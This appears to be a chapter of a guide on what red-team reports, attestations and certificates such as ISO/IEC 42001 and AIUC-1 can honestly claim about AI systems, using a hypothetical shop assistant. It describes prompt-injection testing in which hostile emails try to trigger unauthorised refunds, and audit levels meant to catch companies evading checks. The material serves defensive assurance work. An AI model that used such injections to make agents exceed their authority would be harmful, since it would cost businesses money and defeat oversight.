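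The shop's assistant is not a medical device and is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, but the shop could still borrow the idea of a change plan for its contract with the testers. The plan might allow a move to a new model if none of the 400 recorded attacks causes an unacceptable outcome in ten runs each, and a tester then spends a day looking for new attacks and finds none. The April update could have gone ahead on those terms. The email tool could not have, because it gave the assistant a new ability and the plan would have covered only changes of model.

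## What a report, an attestation and a certificate can claim

Suppose the shop's audit ends on 12 June without a wrong refund, and the marketing team wants to print "independently certified secure" under the chat window. So far the shop has only the testers' report. The testers could also sign an attestation, a short statement that a specified test took place or that the assistant met specified criteria, but a certificate would have to come from a certifying body.

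The type of document does not determine how much a reader can conclude from it. An attestation may confirm only that a test took place, and a report may end with a claim much stronger than its tests support.

### Five claims in order of strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can a red-team audit supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The testers tried these attacks, and these ones worked | Transcripts, logs, versions and the number of runs | Yes |
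| This control stopped these attacks | Results of the same attacks with the control on and off | Yes, if the testers can switch the control off |
| This configuration met these criteria on these dates | Criteria fixed in advance, a list of versions and a check of every criterion | Only for criteria that an attack can test |
| The organisation has a working process for managing the risks | Policies, interviews and records from several months | No, but it can expose a breakdown |
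| The system is secure | Proof that no attack would work, including attacks nobody has invented | No |

Even the weakest claim requires care. Ajayi warns that a single surprising answer is not necessarily a reproducible security finding, and tells testers to separate the harm they observed from harm that is plausible but untested. If a tester gets the assistant to reveal the name of the refund tool, the leaked name is the observed result. It is a guess that a thief could use the name to steal a refund until somebody tries it.

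To claim that a control stopped an attack, the testers have to rule out other causes. If 33 hostile emails all fail, the shop's own filter may have blocked them, or the model may have ignored them. The testers can switch off the filter in the staging copy and send the emails again. If eight of them now trigger a wrong refund, the testers can conclude that the filter stopped those eight. If they all still fail, the shop has no evidence that the filter does anything. The testers cannot run this comparison for the provider's filters.

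A claim about criteria also depends on how demanding the criteria are. The shop and its testers might agree beforehand that the refund code must reject every request above $200 and that none of the 33 emails may cause a wrong refund in ten runs. The testers can check both, but they can't find out whether the shop deletes old chats after 90 days by attacking the assistant. Someone would have to look at the deletion records.

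A red team can sometimes disprove a claim about a process. If a former developer's password still works, the shop's procedure for removing access has failed at least once. If the testers find no such passwords, the procedure may be good, or only one developer may ever have left and a careful manager may have made sure that person's access was removed.

A claim in the table does not necessarily include the ones above it. A company with an excellent process may still launch a weak assistant, and the reverse is also possible. A customer who wants to know whether the assistant resists hostile emails therefore learns little from evidence about the company's process, even though "we manage our AI risks well" is the more ambitious claim.

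### Three kinds of accountant's report

Accountants have separate names for engagements that lead to weaker and stronger conclusions. The table shows what an accountant might write about the shop's refunds for each type.

| Engagement | What the accountant does | What she might write |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out a list of steps agreed with the client and reports the results without an opinion | "We compared 50 refunds with the payment company's records and found two differences" |
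| Limited assurance | Does enough work to say whether anything suggests a material error | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the refund records are materially wrong" |
| Reasonable assurance | Gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to a low level | "In our opinion, the refund records are correct in all material respects" |

Readers of an agreed-upon procedures report draw their own conclusions. The international standard for these engagements, ISRS 4400, requires the client to acknowledge that the procedures suit the purpose. The accountant does not vouch that the procedures were sufficient, for example that checking 50 refunds was enough.

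In a limited-assurance engagement, which American accountants call a review, the accountant words her conclusion negatively because she has done less work. She may rely mostly on questioning staff and comparing figures. Reasonable assurance requires more testing and leads to a positive opinion. Financial audits and SOC 2 examinations both give reasonable assurance. It is called "reasonable" because even a careful auditor can miss a well-hidden fraud.

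A typical red-team report most resembles an accountant's report on agreed-upon procedures. The client and the testers agree on the targets and the kinds of attack, and the most reliable part of the report is its factual account of what happened. Unlike the accountant, though, red-teamers choose their next attack as they go, rate the severity of what they find and recommend repairs. The accountant follows the agreed list and leaves such judgements to the reader.

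The shop's testers should not borrow accountants' terms, even though a sentence such as "we found no way to obtain a wrong refund" sounds like limited assurance. An accountant who gives limited assurance must have suitable criteria and must plan her work to cover whatever could make the subject materially wrong. The testers spend ten days on the attacks that look most promising, and nobody has agreed how many hostile emails would be enough to support a conclusion about all hostile emails. For the same reasons, it would be wrong for them to write "We provide reasonable assurance that the assistant is secure."

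### Salesforce's summary of a five-day test

Companies that commission tests often show customers only a summary. Salesforce, the customer-records company, lists a *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* on its compliance website for a test dated 11 to 15 December 2023. Salesforce describes the document as an attestation of the latest vulnerability test, but warns that it leaves out the vulnerabilities and is "intended only to provide information on the tests performed and scope of testing".

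That description is honest, but the claim is very weak. It covers the attacks tried but not which ones worked, so a customer cannot tell whether the testers found nothing or a dozen serious flaws. Salesforce adds that it tracks and resolves flaws under its own policy, and that its SOC 2 report contains a third party's assessment of how it does so. A customer with both documents would know that a test took place and that the company has a process for fixing flaws, but not whether any particular flaw from December remained.

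Two other details could mislead a hurried reader. The entry's title ends with "OpenAI", but it is unclear from the description whether the testers attacked OpenAI's systems or Salesforce's use of them, so the customer would have to check the attached summary. Salesforce last updated the entry on 25 November 2024, more than eleven months after the test, and a customer who saw only that date and the word "latest" might think the test was recent.

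Salesforce has a good reason to withhold details, since a public list of unfixed flaws would help attackers. But a company can publish the number of findings, their severity and how many it has fixed without explaining how to exploit any of them. Customers would learn much more from those three facts than from the dates.

### Cure53's conclusion about ExpressAI

In Cure53's report on ExpressAI, the encrypted chat service, Heiderich and colleagues list 19 findings with the status of each and tell ExpressVPN that the results show a need for "targeted repairs and hardening". In the last substantive sentence, however, they conclude that the product "meets its stated privacy objectives".

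Accountants give this kind of positive conclusion only in reasonable assurance engagements. Cure53 had more evidence for it than most testers would, because its team read the source code, examined the encryption and checked the fixes.

The claim covers only the product's stated objectives, which ExpressVPN chooses, so the product can meet them and still lack something users want. For example, the lack of forward secrecy did not count against the conclusion, because protecting old chats from a leaked password was not a stated design goal. A user who assumes "privacy" includes her old chats could easily misunderstand the claim.

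The conclusion also needs a date. ExpressVPN repaired the browser's faulty attestation check only during the test, and Cure53's table gives the status of repairs "as of March 2026". The conclusion is believable for the repaired version but not for the one the testers first received. An advertisement that quotes only the final sentence omits that distinction and the list of findings the company declined to fix.

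A more careful version of ExpressVPN's claim would list the objectives and state that the testers considered them met, after repairs, in the March 2026 staging version. It would also state that nobody tested how the models respond to hostile prompts.

### The dispute over HireVue's audit

In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy. HireVue quoted the auditors' conclusion that its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias.

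Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit report and argued in Fast Company that month that it did not show that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased, because the auditors had examined only one narrow use of the software. They had not examined facial analysis, which had attracted much of the criticism of the company.

HireVue had a reasonable case too. It had volunteered for an outside audit when few of its competitors had, and it quoted a conclusion the auditors had reached. It also announced that it was removing facial analysis from its assessments, which left little reason to audit that component.

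Engler's objection is still the stronger one. The quotation was accurate, but it left out the audit's scope. A job applicant who read that "the assessments" worked as advertised would naturally think this included the assessment she had taken, which the auditors might never have seen. The shop would make the same mistake if it advertised that "our AI" had passed when the testers had seen only the assistant on its website.

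### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system

The best-known certificate in AI, for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, not a product. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a standards seller's catalogue entry, lists the object of certification as an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs its use of AI.

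To qualify, the shop would have to assess the risks of its AI systems, assign people to manage them, audit itself and correct what goes wrong, among other things. Suppose a stranger's email then triggers a wrong refund. The shop could keep its certificate if it noticed the theft, found the cause and fixed it through the procedure it had described to the auditors. A management system is supposed to handle failures, so having one does not mean that they never happen.

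ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard to ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificate, including the competence of their auditors, according to the Estonian standards body EVS (2025). Accreditation organisations check these bodies in turn. The certifier BSI, for example, has accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from organisations in three countries. A buyer can therefore be fairly confident that someone competent examined the company's procedures, but cannot infer from the certificate that anyone red-teamed its chatbot.

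### AIUC-1 certifies an AI agent

AIUC-1 is closer to what the shop's marketing team has in mind, because it applies to a specific AI agent and includes attacks on that agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* describes the scheme and includes the July 2026 version of the standard, which has 51 requirements in force. AIUC filed the response that month with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

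#### Who does what

The parts that AIUC plays are easiest to see in a table.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC |
| Accrediting the auditors | AIUC |
| Helping the vendor close gaps before the audit | AIUC |
| Attacking the agent | AIUC |
| Auditing the vendor's controls | An accredited outside firm |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Selling insurance for certified agents | AIUC |

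Schellman was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor. According to its *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps and works with the vendor to fix them, then tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Afterwards, the outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms to the standard. BSI now also offers the audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation.

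#### How far the certificate extends

AIUC applies the standard to "identified agentic systems", so a vendor with ten agents can certify one. The scope depends on the agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends a scope that includes model versions, prompts, retrieval sources, memory, tools, permissions, spending limits and the points where a human must approve an action. It adds that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled.

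The 51 requirements do not include an audit of the company that supplies the model. The vendor must instead have a procedure for checking its model providers' data handling, protection of personal information, security and compliance. AIUC's attacks do reach the provider's model through the agent, much as the shop's testers reach it through chat and email. This resembles carving out the provider's infrastructure while testing the model's behaviour. A document dividing responsibilities between the AI platform and the company that deploys it would help a buyer see what is missing, but AIUC makes it optional.

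AIUC advises banks that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that the bank has configured the product properly. The same is true of AIUC's own certificates. If the shop bought a certified assistant and connected it to a mailbox open to strangers, it could learn little about the safety of that connection from the vendor's certificate.

#### Twelve months, with tests every three

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent. These include tests for resistance to attack, harmful output, out-of-scope answers, risks the customer has defined, invented facts and misuse of tools.

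Quarterly tests are much better than an annual one, but a vendor whose model alias switches to a new model every two months could change models between tests. AIUC's filing lists many changes that should prompt a new assessment of the affected parts, from a new model version to a larger transaction limit. AIUC presents this list as advice to regulators, but under the standard itself, the vendor decides which changes need formal approval and records who approved them.

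#### Zeltser's cautions

The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which agent to certify. AIUC has since proposed a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, but a definition would not stop a vendor from choosing its safest agent. Schellman reports that organisations with several agents typically start with the riskiest, which would be good practice.

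Zeltser also points out that the vendor chooses its auditor. Auditing firms compete for repeat business, and he thinks promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged the credibility of SOC reports.

He is most concerned about the number of roles AIUC combines. He cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who argues that the arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares it to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. According to Schellman, AIUC helps a vendor repair its controls and then tests the result. A failed test would therefore also reflect badly on AIUC's own advice.

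Zeltser recommends that buyers make four checks:

- Find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the scope is just "the agent", it probably doesn't cover the product the buyer will use.
- Look at how anyone tested the controls on safety and harm to society, because a vendor can satisfy some of these with documents alone.
- Ask whether the vendor also holds ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management around the agent.
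- Ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

The July 2026 text partly addresses the second point by requiring vendors to have outsiders test for harmful output every three months. But vendors may "implement or document" their safeguards against the misuse of an agent in cyberattacks or weapons development, so Zeltser's caution still applies to those safeguards.

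#### The case in the standard's favour

AIUC's founders answer the charge about incentives by arguing that if the company certified weak agents and then insured them, it would lose money on the claims. This is a better safeguard than rating agencies had, since they did not pay when a bond failed. Its strength depends on how many certified agents AIUC insures, how much of each loss it bears and which losses the policies cover. If a certified agent gives bad advice that no policy covers, AIUC's reputation suffers but it pays no claim.

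A second argument is that the certificate requires more technical evidence than its rivals. Sensiba says that before AIUC issues a certificate, auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. Sensiba sells these audits, so its claim that no other certification does this should be checked independently. It is still fair to say that the certificate requires more technical evidence than one for policies and procedures.

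AIUC's filing illustrates this evidence with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor would show the auditor how it restricts the refund tool, limits transactions and logs the agent's actions. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. The standard's controls include limits on both the rate and size of transactions, so an auditor who applied the standard to the shop's assistant would notice if the shop had capped the size of refunds but not their number.

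The certificate can therefore support the claim that a named agent met named criteria when the auditor and the testers examined it. AIUC does not claim more. It tells regulators that certification should not imply "a guarantee of safety" and that the organisation using the agent remains accountable. AIUC, itself an assurance company, also warns that if everyone relies on a few assurance companies or methods, they may all share the same false confidence.

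### Four levels of confidence in an audit

A certificate usually gives a yes or no, but two audits that reach the same answer can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most advanced models. The level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, so an auditor could, in principle, reach a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

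| Level | What the auditors assume | What they might conclude | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The company's statements are largely true | In three weeks, they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | The areas they sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them | They repeated the company's own capability tests, and it followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
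| AAL-3, high | Their monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks, and well-studied cryptography holds | The company obeyed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

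An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors can query several versions of a model, switch its safety classifiers on and off, and interview key staff. They can find glaring problems, but they would probably miss a dangerous ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, or a model the company did not mention. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit.

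For AAL-2, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence instead of relying on the company's statements. They read records of decisions, interview people in several departments and compare statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They would catch a company that published only its most flattering test results, but not one that hid a whole project from them.

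AAL-3 requires an engagement of several years, with access to every model's weights and permission to examine any part of the company. The auditors would also track the company's computing power, since a large secret training run should leave some of it unaccounted for. Someone other than the company would have to pay them. A very sceptical outsider might still worry that the company had tampered with the monitoring.

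AAL-4 is for relationships with almost no trust, such as an agreement between the United States and China. It would involve tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and the destruction of sample chips to look for hidden changes. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control.

The dates in the table are the paper's estimates, and those for the two highest levels depend on large investments beginning soon. Until someone completes a pilot, no company can credibly claim AAL-3 or AAL-4. The name "limited assurance" for AAL-1 could cause confusion, because accountants already use the term for a type of engagement with its own professional rules.

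The shop's audit does not fit any of the levels. Its testers could read the shop's code, which is more than AAL-1 auditors need, but they could not switch off the provider's classifiers or interview its staff. The useful part of the scheme for the shop is stating what the auditors took on trust. The shop's testers assumed, for example, that the provider served the model version it named.

### Rewriting "independently certified secure"

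Each word of the marketing team's slogan claims something the shop cannot support. The testers did come from outside, but the shop hired them and agreed on what they would attack, so "independently" needs at least that explanation. Nobody certified anything; Ajayi explicitly says that his method does not provide certification, and neither would any ordinary red-team engagement. No audit can produce the evidence that "secure" would require.

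The replacement should describe the test, its result and its main exclusion in words a customer can understand. It should not hide bad news either. Suppose the testers also got the assistant to promise a 90-day return window that the shop does not offer, and the shop has not yet fixed this. A sentence about refunds alone would be accurate but selective. The shop could write:

> "From 1 to 12 June 2026, outside testers we hired sent 33 hostile emails, ten times each, to a test copy of our support assistant. None caused a wrong refund, but the testers got the assistant to promise return terms we don't offer. They did not test our AI provider's own systems."

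The shop can defend every part of this statement with the scope page, the refund log and the transcripts. Beside the statement, the shop should link to a summary that lists the versions tested and the status of each finding. When the provider replaces the model, the statement will still be true, but the shop should add that the assistant now runs on a model the testers did not attack.
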